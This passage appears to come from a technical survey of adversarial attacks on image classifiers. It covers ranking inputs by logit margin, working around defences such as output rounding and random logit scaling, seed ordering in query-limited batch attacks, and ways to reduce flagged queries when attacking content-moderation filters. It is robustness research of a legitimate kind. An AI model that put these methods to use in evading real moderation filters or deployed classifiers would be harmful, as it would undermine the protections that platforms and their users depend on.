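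Rounding has little effect on the margins of the inputs that an attacker wants most. If a service rounds to two decimal places, A's margin could be between 0.02 and 0.06 and B's between 1.80 and 2.00, so their order doesn't change. Rounding affects the margins of confident inputs more because their second-highest probability is tiny. Reported probabilities of 0.998 and 0.001 imply a margin between 6.5 and 7.6. With two decimal places, the same probabilities are reported as 1.00 and 0.00, and the formula divides by zero. The attacker then knows only that the input belongs near the bottom of the list.

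If a service returns probabilities for only its top five classes, the attacker can still compute the logit margin, which depends only on the ratio p1/p2. Some services may rescale the five probabilities to add up to 1, which raises the top probability but doesn't change the ratio. The attacker can only bound the entropy, because they don't know how the remaining probability is spread over the other classes.

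If the service returns only the top probability, p1, the logit margin is also known only to within a range. With K classes, the runner-up's probability is at least (1 − p1)/(K − 1), an equal share of the remaining probability, and at most 1 − p1, all of it. When p1 is 0.9, the margin is between 2.2 and 4.5 with 11 classes, and between 2.2 and 9.1 with 1,000. The attacker can then rank inputs only by top probability, which is least reliable when there are many classes.

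A defender can also falsify the margin. *Random Logit Scaling* (Dashtbani, Dousti Gandomani and Sadeghzadeh, 2026) proposes multiplying all the logits by a random factor before softmax. The predicted label stays the same, but the margin computed from the returned probabilities is the true margin times the factor. Inputs with margins of 2 and 3 would appear to have margins of 4 and 3 if the factors were 2 and 1, which reverses their order. If the service draws a new factor for every query, an attacker could repeat each query and average the results.

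### Softmax saturation

Top probabilities cluster near 1, as in the linear example, because the curve that converts a logit margin into a probability flattens as the margin grows. With two classes, its slope is p1(1 − p1), which is 0.25 at a margin of 0, 0.0066 at a margin of 5, and about 0.00005 at a margin of 10. The probability gap flattens too. *Not All Adversarial Examples Require a Complex Defense* (Ozbulak, Van Messem and De Neve, 2019) plots this effect for a small two-class network, in which the largest logit keeps rising with distance from the boundary after the softmax output has levelled off.

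When 32-bit arithmetic rounds the top probability p1 to 1, the small probabilities still preserve the missing detail, because the same arithmetic stores a value such as 10⁻⁹ to about seven significant figures. The logarithm of p1/p2 therefore stays accurate up to margins of about 87, as long as the service returns small probabilities unrounded. A tester who saves results to four decimal places loses this detail.

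Saturation also hides how far an attack has gone. *How the Softmax Output is Misleading* (Ozbulak, De Neve and Van Messem, 2018) describes three altered photographs of an arctic fox that a network classified as "radio" with a confidence of 1, although their largest logits were roughly 100, 500 and 4,000. No genuine image in the ImageNet validation set gave that network a logit much above 52.

The same researchers then raised the scores of two wrong classes together. Confidence stayed at about 0.6, while the images fooled a second network more and more often. The logit margin would also have been small, since these images lay near the boundary between two wrong classes and far from their original class. A small margin shows only that the two leading classes have similar scores. The boundary between them is the one of interest when the model classifies a seed correctly, because the leading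 class is then the right one, but it may not be when an attack has already pushed the input into a wrong class.

Saturation can make confident inputs look harder to flip than they are. Many attacks follow the gradient of cross-entropy loss, the negative logarithm of the true class's probability. This gradient shrinks towards zero as the probability approaches 1, as Gao, Wang and colleagues (2022) describe in *Fast and Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with Minimum-Margin Attack*. An attack that follows it can stall on a confident input even when the decision boundary is close, and a tester might take the failure as proof that confidence predicted difficulty.

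Attacks that use the difference between two logits avoid the problem. On an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 model (one trained on perturbed images), Gao and colleagues' attack succeeded on 5,219 of 10,000 images when it used logits and on 5,172 when it used softmax probabilities. This gap is small, but it may be larger on ordinary models because adversarially trained ones tend to be less confident.

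### Temperature can reorder top probabilities

Temperature scaling, a calibration method that divides every logit by a constant T, changes how much the lower-scoring classes affect the top class's probability. All of them affect it when T is high, but only the classes with logits closest to the highest have much effect when T is low.

Suppose input A has logits of 1, 0 and −10, and input B has logits of 1.5, 0 and 0. At temperature T = 1, their top probabilities are 0.73 and 0.69, so B appears easier to flip. At T = 0.5, they are 0.88 and 0.91, so A appears easier to flip. The order changes at a temperature of about 0.72, where both top probabilities are 0.80. The logit margins are 1 and 1.5 at T = 1, and 2 and 3 at T = 0.5. Their order never changes, because temperature divides both margins by the same number.

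*Rethinking Calibration for Early-Exit Neural Networks* (2025) gives an example with three images and four classes in which temperatures of 3, 1 and 0.3 rank the images in three different orders. The table adds the logit margins and a temperature of 0.1.

| Image | Probabilities at T = 1 | Logit margin at T = 1 | Top probability, T = 3 | T = 1 | T = 0.3 | T = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0.45, 0.40, 0.10, 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.328 | 0.450 | 0.594 | 0.765 |
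| Q | 0.40, 0.20, 0.20, 0.20 | 0.69 | 0.296 | 0.400 | 0.771 | 0.997 |
| R | 0.38, 0.30, 0.26, 0.06 | 0.24 | 0.299 | 0.380 | 0.575 | 0.896 |

Top probability puts the images in the same order as the logit margin only at a temperature of 0.1, with P lowest, then R, then Q. Liang and colleagues prove that as the temperature falls towards zero, the orders by top probability and by entropy always approach the order by logit margin.

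It is less clear how often this matters in practice. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025) argues that swaps are rare, because two inputs have equal top probabilities only at isolated temperatures. But once the temperature passes such a point, the order stays reversed until the two inputs tie again, if they ever do. In the example above, the order is reversed at every temperature below 0.72. *What Can We Learn From The Selective Prediction And Uncertainty Estimation Performance* (2023) reports that temperature scaling mostly improved how well confidence separated right answers from wrong ones across 523 ImageNet classifiers. The measure of separation depends only on the order of the inputs, so at least some inputs must have changed places.

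For an attacker, who may not know what temperature the operator of a service has chosen, the logit margin is the safer choice.

### Targeted attacks

An untargeted attack aims for any wrong class, while a targeted attack aims for one the attacker has chosen. Dashtbani and colleagues give the quantity that each typically tries to push below zero. For an untargeted attack, it is the true class's score minus the largest score among the other classes. For a targeted attack, it is the largest score among the non-target classes minus the target's score. If the scores are logits and the model classifies the unmodified seed correctly, the untargeted quantity starts at the logit margin. The targeted quantity starts at z1 − zt, where t is the target class, and an attacker can compute it as ln(p1/pt).

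Each input therefore has K − 1 targeted scores, and its rank depends on the target. Input A scores 0.04 if the target is its runner-up and 5.42 if the target is any of the nine trailing classes. Input B scores 1.90 for every target. An attacker should start with A if the target is A's runner-up, and with B if the target trails in both inputs. If the service returns every probability, one query per input is enough to compute all the scores, although 1,000 seeds and 1,000 classes produce 999,000 of them. If the service returns only the top five probabilities, the attacker can't score most targets.

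Targeted attacks need perturbations at least as large as untargeted ones on the same input, because reaching the target class is also a misclassification. The difference z1 − zt may underestimate the perturbation needed, since the target must outscore every other class and a third class may become the highest-scoring one as the perturbation grows.

Testers also have to decide how to combine results for different pairs of original and target classes. *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (2026) defines targeted risk for a single pair, for one target averaged over all original classes, and for all pairs together. The averages weight every class equally so that common classes don't dominate.

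### Why the runner-up may not be the nearest class

The distance to a boundary depends on how large the logit gap is and on how fast it closes. In a linear model with several classes, each gap between the leader and another class i is itself a linear score, with the difference between the two classes' weights as its weights. The formula for two classes then applies to each pair:

L2 distance to the boundary with class i = (z1 − zi) / ‖w1 − wi‖₂.

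The nearest class is the one with the smallest ratio of score gap to weight-difference norm. If the runner-up trails by 1.0 and the norm is 2, its boundary is 0.5 away. If another class trails by 2.0 and the norm is 10, its boundary is only 0.2 away, so that class is nearer despite its lower score. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues built DeepFool on this rule. In a neural network, the difference between the gradients of the two logits replaces the weight difference, and DeepFool recalculates the ratios as the input moves.

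Gao and colleagues found that, on adversarially trained models, an attack that increased the score of the highest-scoring wrong class at each step succeeded on 49.1 per cent of CIFAR-10 images and 74.6 per cent of CIFAR-100 images. Targeting each wrong class separately raised these rates to 51.4 and 76.5 per cent, but required one attack per class.

### How MALT chooses target classes

Melamed, Yehudai and Shamir (2024), in *MALT Powers Up Adversarial Attacks*, use the distance rule to decide which classes are worth attacking. Their comparison is with AutoAttack, a combination of four attacks that researchers use as the standard measure of robustness. AutoAttack's targeted attacks try the nine wrong classes with the highest logits. MALT works as follows:

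1. Take the 100 wrong classes with the highest logits.
2. For each one, divide its logit gap by the norm of the difference between its gradient and the leader's.
3. Attack the nine classes with the smallest ratios in turn, and stop at the first success.

The method needs full access to the model because it uses gradients. It calculates the ratios only once, at the unmodified image, so it relies on the gradients changing little within the perturbation limit. Melamed and colleagues found that the logits of adversarially trained networks stayed close to a straight-line prediction along the paths they plotted, though less so for an image that AutoAttack had failed to flip.

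They ran both methods on nine adversarially trained models. Robust accuracy is the share of test images that a model still classifies correctly after the attack, so lower figures mean a stronger attack.

| Images | Models | Robust accuracy, MALT minus AutoAttack | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 4 | 0 to −0.07 points | 3.4 to 3.9 times |
| ImageNet | 5 | −0.02 to −0.06 points | 4.9 to 5.2 times |

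MALT flipped every image that AutoAttack flipped, plus a few more. In two of the extra ImageNet cases, the classes that worked ranked 18th and 52nd by logit, outside the nine that AutoAttack targets. But the gains were tiny, at most seven of 10,000 test images on CIFAR-100 and three of 5,000 on ImageNet, and one CIFAR-100 model showed no difference.

MALT is faster than AutoAttack mostly because it runs fewer attacks. Melamed and colleagues count up to 1,900 passes through the network per image for MALT and up to 9,727 for AutoAttack. One component of AutoAttack runs the same basic attack as MALT on the nine highest-logit classes and accounts for 1,800 of AutoAttack's passes. MALT's better targeting adds 100 passes to that 1,800 and, on these models, made AutoAttack's other components unnecessary.

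Gao and colleagues' results help to explain why the gains are so small. On adversarially trained models, attacking only the three most probable wrong classes, rather than all of them, kept 99.1 per cent of the successes on CIFAR-10, 99.5 per cent on CIFAR-100 and 98.8 per cent on SVHN, a collection of house-number photographs. On CIFAR-100 it took about 3 per cent of the time. The nearest class is usually among the few most probable, even if it isn't the runner-up. A tester who wants a precise robustness figure has reason to calculate the ratios, but one who is only sorting seeds loses little by using the logits.

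### Choosing a target during the attack

An attacker who sees only probabilities can't compute gradients directly. In *Opportunistic Target Selection*, Tariolle and Yger (2026) study black-box attacks that try only to lower the true class's probability. As it falls, the freed probability spreads over the other classes, and the attack may drift towards one wrong class and then another without reaching any of them. They propose running the attack for a few steps, then picking the wrong class with the highest probability and targeting it for the remaining steps.

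They tested this on 100 ImageNet photographs and five ordinary classifiers, with a limit of 10,000 steps per attack. SimBA makes small changes one at a time and keeps those that help. Square Attack changes random square patches. The gains were largest on ResNet-50, the hardest of the five to attack. SimBA's success rate there rose from 43 to 70 per cent, and Square Attack's rose from 81 to 94 per cent. Aiming at a random wrong class instead lowered the rates to 14 and 53 per cent.

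An attacker can mostly tell which class to target before the attack starts. When Tariolle and Yger targeted the runner-up class on the unmodified image, SimBA succeeded 79 per cent of the time, compared with 80 per cent when they used the opening steps. Square Attack succeeded 96 per cent of the time either way, though five opening steps raised this to 99 per cent. The query that gives an attacker the logit margin for sorting therefore also identifies a good target. These results don't show that the runner-up is the nearest class, because Tariolle and Yger compared it with the class that an untargeted attack ends up in, which may not be the nearest either.

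The benefit of fixing a target class depends on the attack and the model. Tariolle and Yger switched Square Attack to cross-entropy loss for their main tests. It normally uses the logit margin, which already tracks the leading wrong class at every step, and in that form it reached a 98.7 per cent success rate on ResNet-50 with or without a fixed target. A fixed target also did not help on two adversarially trained models, where most images either flipped within 100 steps or never flipped. All the tests used 1,000 classes, and Tariolle and Yger expect smaller gains with fewer, because the probability is then less spread out.

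## Spending a limited query budget on the easiest inputs first

A score such as the logit margin lets an attacker rank a pool of seeds, but each score requires a query to the target model. Ranking is worthwhile only if it saves more queries than it uses. The main published test is the batch attack in *Hybrid Batch Attacks*, which Suya and colleagues released as a preprint in 2019 and presented at USENIX Security in August 2020. Newer attacks need far fewer queries, so the figures below are more useful for comparing seed orders than for estimating how many queries an attack needs today.

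### An early test on 500 cats

The idea first appeared in a 2018 poster, *Adversaries Don't Care About Averages*, in which Suya, Evans and Tian tried to make a neural network label 500 CIFAR-10 photographs of cats as "ship". They used ZOO and AutoZOOM, two attacks that estimate the model's gradient from the probabilities it returns. ZOO needed an average of 32,590 queries per image. AutoZOOM, a more query-efficient version, averaged 4,263 but stopped after 10,000 queries on any one image.

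AutoZOOM's average comes from a very uneven distribution. About 180 of the 500 images reached the limit and used 1.8 million of the roughly 2.1 million queries. The other 320 took only about 1,000 queries each.

The researchers then attacked the images in order of the probability that the network gave to "ship", highest first. With AutoZOOM, the first 50 successes took 3.7 per cent of the queries needed in random order. That was 1.5 times the number needed in the best possible order, which an attacker could know only after attacking every image. Scoring the pool takes 500 queries, or ten per success. This makes little difference to the result, because random order took at least 4,263 queries per success, and 3.7 per cent of that is 158.

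### Trying transfers before longer attacks

The full study combined two kinds of attack. A transfer attack perturbs an image until it fools the attacker's own local models, then sends the result to the target once. An optimisation attack, such as AutoZOOM, queries the target repeatedly and uses the returned scores to improve the perturbation. Suya and colleagues found that a failed transfer was usually a better starting point for the optimisation attack than the original image. Their two-phase strategy works as follows:

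1. Perturb every seed against a group of local models with projected gradient descent, which takes small steps along the gradient and stays within the perturbation limit. This uses no queries to the target.
2. Rank the seeds by how many local models the perturbed version fools, most first. Break ties by the number of steps the local attack took, fewest first.
3. Send each perturbed seed to the target once, in that order, and stop if enough of them succeed.
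4. Rank the remaining seeds by target loss, a score calculated from the probabilities that the target returned in step 3.
5. Run the optimisation attack on each seed in the new order, starting from its failed transfer. On CIFAR-10, give up on a seed after 4,000 queries.

The researchers also ranked the transfers by the gap between the local models' two highest class probabilities. The results did not differ significantly from those of counting attack steps, so a local model's confidence predicted transfers about as well as a full attack on that model did.

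### Target loss and the logit margin

For an untargeted attack on an image with true class y,

target loss = ln p_y − ln p_j, or zero if that is negative,

where j is the most probable of the other classes. For a targeted attack with target class t,

target loss = ln p_j − ln p_t, or zero if that is negative,

where j is now the most probable class other than t. The loss reaches zero when the attack reaches the decision boundary.

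For an unmodified seed that the target model classifies correctly, the untargeted loss equals the logit margin, ln(p1/p2). An untargeted attack that starts from the original images and ranks them by target loss therefore directly tests ranking by logit margin.

In the two-phase strategy, the attacker calculates the loss at the failed transfer instead of at the original seed, which can change the order. Suppose one seed has class probabilities of 0.70, 0.20 and 0.10, and another has 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10. Their losses are 1.25 and 0.69, so the second seems easier to attack. If the local attack changes the first seed's probabilities to 0.45, 0.40 and 0.15 and the second's to 0.55, 0.35 and 0.10, the losses become 0.12 and 0.45, and the attacker should continue with the first.

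Target loss compares the true class with the wrong class that scores highest when the attacker measures the loss. The drift between wrong classes that Tariolle and Yger describe is greater on models that are harder to attack, so on those models a low starting loss may be a less reliable sign that an input is easy to attack.

### What the order saved on CIFAR-10

The first test used 1,000 seeds, an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 model and an L-infinity perturbation limit of 0.05, with pixel values from 0 to 1. AutoZOOM started from the original images, and any wrong class counted as a success. The table gives averages over five runs, and its third column is the second minus 1,000.

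| Successes | Target-loss order | Less 1,000 for scoring | Best possible order | Random order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,070 | 70 | 34 | 25,005 |
| 20 | 1,170 | 170 | 119 | 51,325 |
| 50 | 1,765 | 765 | 581 | 130,284 |
| 100 | 3,502 | 2,502 | 2,002 | 261,883 |

Suya and colleagues don't say whether the target-loss totals include the query used to score each seed, but they almost certainly do. Otherwise the first ten successes would have taken 107 queries each and the next ten only 10 each, even though the ranking is meant to put the easiest seeds first. Without the scoring queries, the number of queries per success rises from 7 for the first ten to 10 for the next ten and 35 for the last fifty.

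About 93 per cent of the 1,070 queries were used for ranking the images. The ranking was very good, since reaching 100 successes took only 25 per cent more attack queries than the best possible total. The ten easiest images took an average of 3.4 queries each. AutoZOOM uses two queries per step, so these images must have started very close to the decision boundary.

The two-phase strategy needed 20.4 queries for ten successes, while the random-order baseline, which runs the full optimisation attack on each seed before moving to the next, needed 24,054. All ten of the two-phase strategy's successes came from transfers, so target loss played no part. An attacker who only tries transfers, in random order, gets ten successes in 100.8 queries. Most of the reduction therefore comes from trying transfers first, and ranking them with the local models reduces the number of queries by a further factor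 of five.

Once the direct transfers are used up, attacking the remaining seeds in order of target loss saves queries. About 101 of the 1,000 seeds transferred directly. Getting ten more successes brought the total to 1,248 queries in target-loss order, 3,465 in order of local attack steps and 26,336 in random order. These totals appear to include the 1,000 transfer attempts, since the plot of the second phase starts at 1,000 queries. If so, the ten extra successes took about 250 queries with target loss and about 2,500 with local steps.

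Better local models leave harder seeds for the second phase. With adversarially trained local models, about 407 seeds transferred directly, and getting ten more successes brought the total to 2,086 queries, even when attacking the seeds in target-loss order.

### The ImageNet result

The second test used 100 seeds and an ordinary ImageNet model. The attack was targeted, and the target for each image was the class to which the model assigned the lowest probability. AutoZOOM again started from the original images.

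| Successes | Target-loss order | Random order, as published | Random order, at the full average cost | Best possible order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32,490 | 22,178 | 44,354 | 7,492 |
| 2 | 58,665 | 66,532 | 88,708 | 16,590 |
| 5 | 89,541 | 199,595 | 221,770 | 49,255 |
| 10 | 257,594 | 421,365 | 443,540 | 114,832 |

According to the published figures, the first success took 46 per cent more queries in target-loss order than in random order, although target-loss order did better for larger shares of the pool. Suya and colleagues speculate, but did not test, that ImageNet models overfit to natural images, so the loss on an unmodified photograph is a poor guide to how hard that photograph is to attack.

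The random-order figures may be too low. AutoZOOM averaged 44,354 queries per success in this setting, but the figure for the first success is 22,178, half of that. The other figures are 1.5, 4.5 and 9.5 times the average, which suggests that the calculation leaves out half a success each time. An attacker working in random order should expect to need about the full average for the first success. Compared with that, ordering inputs by target loss saved 27 per cent of the queries. The CIFAR-10 figures follow the same pattern, but adding the missing half success there makes little difference, raising 25,005 only to 26,320.

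If this reading is right, target loss didn't do worse than chance on ImageNet. It was still a much poorer guide than on CIFAR-10, needing more than four times as many queries as the best possible order to reach the first success. The cause is hard to isolate because the two tests differ in many ways. The ImageNet model was not adversarially trained, the attack was targeted, and there were 1,000 classes instead of ten. A similar score worked well in the 2018 poster, which is evidence that targeted attacks on ordinary models don't cause the problem in general. But the poster used "ship" as a fixed target, and a class chosen because the model rates it least likely may behave differently.

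In the two-phase version, the first success on ImageNet took 28 queries, and the first two took 38.6 in total. Only three or four of the 100 seeds transferred directly, so trying transfers in random order would find the first success after 20 to 25 queries on average. The local ranking therefore gave no advantage for the first success.

The two-phase method took 18,351 queries in total to reach five successes and 78,844 to reach ten. After allowing for the transfers, each success from the optimisation attack took roughly 9,000 to 12,000 queries, compared with an average of 31,174 for seeds that didn't transfer. This fits the researchers' view that target loss is a better guide when calculated on an image that has already moved away from the natural photographs. The evidence is thin, though, because the total for five successes has a stated uncertainty of ±13,175.

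### Setting cut-offs by cost

Query counts from a pilot attack give a tester a better reason to put a cut-off in one place than equal divisions or percentiles do. For any group of seeds,

queries per success = mean queries per attempt / success rate,

where the mean includes the attempts that failed. Take three groups with the following made-up results:

| Group | Success rate | Mean queries per attempt | Queries per success |
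|---|---|---|---|
| Low confidence | 0.9 | 200 | 222 |
| Medium confidence | 0.5 | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| High confidence | 0.1 | 4,000 | 40,000 |

The success rates differ by a factor of nine, but the query counts differ by a factor of 180, because hard seeds fail more often and use more queries when they fail.

Suppose each group has 100 seeds and the budget is 50,000 queries. Attacking the whole low group uses 20,000 queries and gives about 90 successes. The remaining 30,000 queries allow 30 attempts in the medium group, which give about 15 more successes, or about 105 in total. In random order, an attempt takes 1,733 queries on average and succeeds half the time, so the same budget gives about 14 successes.

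To place the cut-offs, the tester sorts the pilot seeds by logit margin, divides them into narrow slices and calculates the queries per success in each slice. The tester sets the upper cut-off where this number exceeds the most queries they are willing to use for one success. If that limit is 5,000, the attacker in this example should stop after the medium group. Narrow slices are better than group averages because a medium group that averages 2,000 queries per success might contain seeds that need 500 and seeds that need 10,000.

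A pilot on the high group takes many queries and gives an imprecise estimate. Attacking 20 of its seeds would take about 80,000 queries and might give two successes. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the success rate would then be about 1 to 32 per cent, so the average number of queries per success could be anywhere from about 12,600 to more than 300,000. Even the lowest figure is six times that of the medium group, so a tester who only needs to decide which group to attack last can use a much smaller pilot.

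### How many seeds to score

An attacker doesn't have to score the whole pool. We can use the CIFAR-10 totals to estimate roughly how many attack queries a smaller sample would need, assuming that a random sample has the same mix of easy and hard seeds. Ten successes from 200 seeds is 5 per cent of the sample. In the full pool, the first 50 successes, also 5 per cent, took 765 attack queries, or about 15 each, so ten should take about 153.

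| Seeds scored | Estimated attack queries for ten successes | Total |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 250 | 350 |
| 200 | 153 | 353 |
| 500 | 85 | 585 |
| 1,000 | 70 | 1,070 |

Scoring between 100 and 200 seeds would cut the total number of queries to about a third of the published figure. Beyond that, each extra score uses more queries than it saves. The best sample size grows with the number of successes wanted, and the figures would be different with a weaker ranking.

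A tester with full access can usually score every seed, because scoring one takes a single pass through the model, while attacking it can take hundreds or thousands. The tester can also use gradients to filter the seeds further. In the two-phase strategy, scoring requires no extra queries because each transfer attempt already returns the probabilities used to compute the target loss.

### When to abandon a seed

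Attacking seeds in random order uses most of the queries on seeds that never flip. On the adversarially trained CIFAR-10 model, AutoZOOM succeeded on 64.3 per cent of seeds and averaged 1,692 queries per seed. Each failed seed used the full 4,000 queries, and together the failed seeds used 84 per cent of all queries. Successful seeds averaged about 410 queries each.

This suggests that the limit was too high for a batch attacker. If successful seeds averaged 410 queries, at most 41 per cent of them needed more than 1,000. A limit of 1,000 would therefore have kept at least 59 per cent of the successes and used no more than about 620 queries per seed. That is at most 1,640 queries per success, compared with 2,632 at the higher limit.

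Suya and colleagues doubled AutoZOOM's default query limit of 2,000 because their targeted attacks aimed for the least likely class, which is harder to reach. With the higher limit, the attacks found 17.2 per cent more adversarial examples on CIFAR-10 and 25.4 per cent more on MNIST. A tester who reports robust accuracy needs to count these late successes, and so should set a high limit.

A batch attacker should keep working on a seed only while flipping it is likely to take fewer additional queries than flipping the next seed in the ranking. Suppose half the seeds in a group flip within 200 queries, another 30 per cent need 1,500, and the rest never flip. Stopping at 200 uses 400 queries per success. Continuing to 1,500 uses 1,300 more on each remaining seed and flips 60 per cent of them, or 2,167 queries for each extra success. If the next group needs 2,000 per success, the attacker should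 move on to it and come back later. Switching between groups works best if the attack can save its progress.

Testers should also state the unit of their limit. The paper gives a limit of 10,000 queries per seed on ImageNet, but AutoZOOM averaged 42,310 there, so the limit may have applied to steps instead.

### Attackers who see only labels

The batch attack assumes that the target returns a probability for every class. Suya and colleagues expected their methods to help attackers who see less, but didn't test this. The first phase needs only labels, because the local models provide the ranking and the attacker only needs to see whether each transfer worked. Without probabilities, the second phase can't use target loss, so the attacker would have to keep the order given by local attack steps. In the CIFAR-10 test, that order needed about an eighth as many queries as random order to reach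 ten extra successes. But the optimisation attack in that test used probabilities, so the saving might not carry over to a label-only attack.

A label-only attacker can also measure an input's distance to the decision boundary along a chosen direction. *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs* (Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr, 2023) describes a method that many label-only attacks use. The attacker picks a direction, finds a misclassified image along it, and uses binary search to find where the label changes. Locating that point to one part in a thousand takes about ten queries, so ranking 1,000 seeds would take about 10,000. As with any successful attack, the resulting distance is only an upper bound on the input margin.

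### Queries of unequal cost

Counting queries assumes that they all cost the same. Debenedetti and colleagues point out that this is rarely true of a filter for banned content. A harmless upload costs the attacker almost nothing, while one that the filter flags can lead to a suspended account. They propose

cost = total queries × base cost + flagged queries × extra cost of a flag.

They then counted flagged queries in existing label-only attacks on an ImageNet model, treating each image's original class as the class the filter flags. The figures are the median number of queries needed to reach an L2 distance of 10 or an L-infinity distance of 8/255.

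| Attack | Norm | Total queries | Flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPT | L2 | 9,731 | 51% |
| Boundary Attack | L2 | 4,555 | 84% |
| Sign-OPT | L2 | 2,873 | 53% |
| HopSkipJump | L2 | 1,752 | 54% |
| HopSkipJump | L-infinity | 3,591 | 50% |
| RayS | L-infinity | 328 | 74% |

The redesigned attacks reduced flagged queries by a factor of 1.5 to 7.3, but some needed far more queries in total. The redesigned HopSkipJump made 350 to 1,400 times as many unflagged queries as the original, so it would be worth using only if one flagged query did the attacker about as much harm as 1,000 unflagged ones.

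Salmani, Abdollahpoorrostam and Moosavi-Dezfooli (2025), in *Rewriting the Budget*, count each flagged query as c* unflagged ones and let the attacker choose any value for c*. They illustrate the trade-off with the social network X, where an account could make 2,400 posts a day but faced suspension after five to ten violations. On their figures, 100 flagged queries would use up ten accounts, while a million unflagged ones would use up about 400.

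Ranking seeds by querying the target model uses more of the budget when flagged queries count for more, because the query that scores an unmodified seed is flagged if the model classifies the seed correctly. Scoring N such seeds counts as N × c* unflagged queries. With c* = 100, scoring the 1,000 CIFAR-10 seeds would count as 100,000. The two-phase strategy found ten successes with 20.4 queries, of which only the 10.4 failures would be flagged, for a total of about 1,050. Ranking with local models therefore has a greater advantage when flagged queries count for more, and an attacker without local models has a stronger reason to score only a small sample.

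*Rewriting the Budget* reduces how much of the query budget each seed uses, but doesn't address the order in which seeds are attacked. It changes existing attacks in two ways. First, where an ordinary binary search tests the midpoint between a misclassified image and the seed, which has an even chance of being flagged, the new search tests a point nearer the misclassified image. With c* = 9, for example, that point is a tenth of the way to the seed, so the chance of a flag is one in ten if the boundary is equally likely to be anywhere along the line. With c* = 1,000, binary search uses about 2.5 times as much of the budget as the new search. Second, in attacks that estimate a gradient by sampling points around the boundary, it moves the sampling towards the unflagged side and gives more weight to the flagged results, which are now rarer.

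Salmani and colleagues tested both changes on 500 ImageNet photographs. The gains were small at cost ratios of 2 and 5, but at ratios of 100 and 1,000 the new gradient estimate alone reduced the median perturbation by 27 to 50 per cent for the same total cost. The conference version, *A General Framework for Black-Box Attacks Under Cost Asymmetry* (2026), claims reductions of up to 40 per cent in some settings.

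They leave for later work the case in which a query's risk depends on the classifier's confidence. In that case, ranking seeds by confidence could give the wrong order of attack. If a platform sends borderline images to human reviewers, low-confidence seeds would need the fewest queries but might carry the greatest risk per query. A service that detects runs of similar queries would instead make high-confidence seeds riskier, because they require longer attacks.

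### Cheaper attacks since 2020

Later research has mostly tried to reduce the number of queries each attack needs, and there seems to be no newer published comparison of seed orders. For example, *PriSM* (Ntais and Avgerinos, 2026) uses local models to guide the search on each image, and reports 30 to 60 per cent fewer queries than attacks without that guidance on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet.

As attacks need fewer queries, scoring takes up a larger share of the budget. If attacking seeds in random order takes about 330 queries per success, close to the median for RayS, ten successes take about 3,300. Scoring 1,000 seeds first would use nearly a third of that, whereas scoring 100 would use 3 per cent.

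## When confidence predicts how easily an input flips

In the batch-attack tests, sorting seeds by target loss worked far better on an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 model than on an ordinary ImageNet model. A small logit margin reduces the number of queries only if the decision boundary is also close to the input. In a neural network, that distance depends on how steeply the score changes around the input.

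### Dividing by the slope

DeepFool treats a network as linear near a given input, with gradients in place of weights. For the two leading classes, this gives

input margin ≈ logit margin / norm of the gradient of the logit margin.

The gradient lists how fast the logit margin changes with each input coordinate. *Improving DNN Robustness to Adversarial Attacks using Jacobian Regularization* (2018) derives the formula for L2 distance by replacing the curved decision boundary with a flat surface that touches it. *Evading classifiers in discrete domains with provable optimality guarantees* (2018) extends the formula to other norms. For an L-infinity limit, the attacker divides the margin by the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's entries, as the linear example did when it used 7 in place of 5.

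Suppose a two-class model has one input where its score is steep and another where it is shallow:

| Input | Logit margin | Confidence | Gradient norm | Estimated distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steep | 1.0 | 0.73 | 20 | 0.05 |
| Shallow | 0.4 | 0.60 | 2 | 0.20 |

An attacker who starts with the lowest-confidence input would choose the shallow one, although it needs a perturbation four times as large as the steep one does. With a perturbation limit of ε = 0.1, the attacker could flip only the steep input, which the classifier labels with higher confidence.

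### How far off the estimate can be

The formula assumes that the slope stays the same all the way to the boundary. *Neural Expansion* (2026) writes out the error. Along a chosen direction,

distance = (logit gap + r) / s,

where s is the rate at which the rival class gains on the leader at the starting point, and r is the correction for the curvature of the logits. If r were 3 for the steep input, its distance would be (1.0 + 3)/20 = 0.20, the same as the shallow input's estimate.

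Yousefzadeh and O'Leary (2019), in *Investigating Decision Boundaries of Trained Neural Networks*, measured the estimate's error on a 12-layer network that distinguishes ships from planes in CIFAR-10. They used optimisation software to search for the boundary point nearest each image, then compared its distance with the estimate. For images within 0.01 of the boundary, the estimate was about half the true distance. For more distant images, it was sometimes a twentieth of the true distance or less.

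Errors in the estimated distance can distort the ranking if they vary in proportion from image to image. For example, an image with a true distance of 0.008 and an estimate half that size would get 0.004, as would an image with a true distance of 0.08 and an estimate a twentieth of that size. The direction of the gradient was more useful than its size. When Yousefzadeh and O'Leary moved each image along the gradient until the prediction changed, the distance moved averaged 1.06 times the true distance. For 7 per cent of images, the path left the range of valid images before it reached a boundary. The network was small and not adversarially trained, so other models may give different errors.

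### The margin-consistency theorem

Ranking inputs by how easily they flip requires only the right order, not accurate distances, and the logit margins of a margin-consistent model give that order. Ngnawé and colleagues call an input vulnerable if its input margin is at most ε, and robust otherwise. They prove that a model is margin-consistent if and only if, for every ε, a cut-off on the logit margin can perfectly separate vulnerable inputs from robust ones.

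To prove that consistency is enough, take any finite set of inputs and any ε. Among the vulnerable inputs, find the one with the largest input margin and use its logit margin as the cut-off. Every other vulnerable input has an input margin no larger than that one's, so by consistency its logit margin is at or below the cut-off. Every robust input has a larger input margin, so its logit margin is above the cut-off. (If no input is vulnerable, a cut-off of zero works.)

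For the other direction, suppose the model is not consistent, so that in some pair of inputs, the one with the larger logit margin is easier to flip. The steep and shallow inputs are such a pair, with margins of 1.0 and 0.4. At ε = 0.1, only the steep input is vulnerable. Any cut-off high enough to include it also includes the shallow input, so no cut-off separates them at this ε.

This half of the proof does not cover ties. If two inputs have exactly the same input margin but different logit margins, the model does not meet the definition, but a cut-off can still work because no ε separates the two inputs. Exact ties should be rare enough not to matter in practice.

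A tester who uses a single fixed ε does not need full consistency. It is enough for every vulnerable input to have a smaller logit margin than every robust one, and the order within each group does not matter.

### Equally spaced class weights

The logit margin comes from the network's last layer, while the attacker changes the input. Ngnawé and colleagues explain in two steps how the margin relates to changes in the input.

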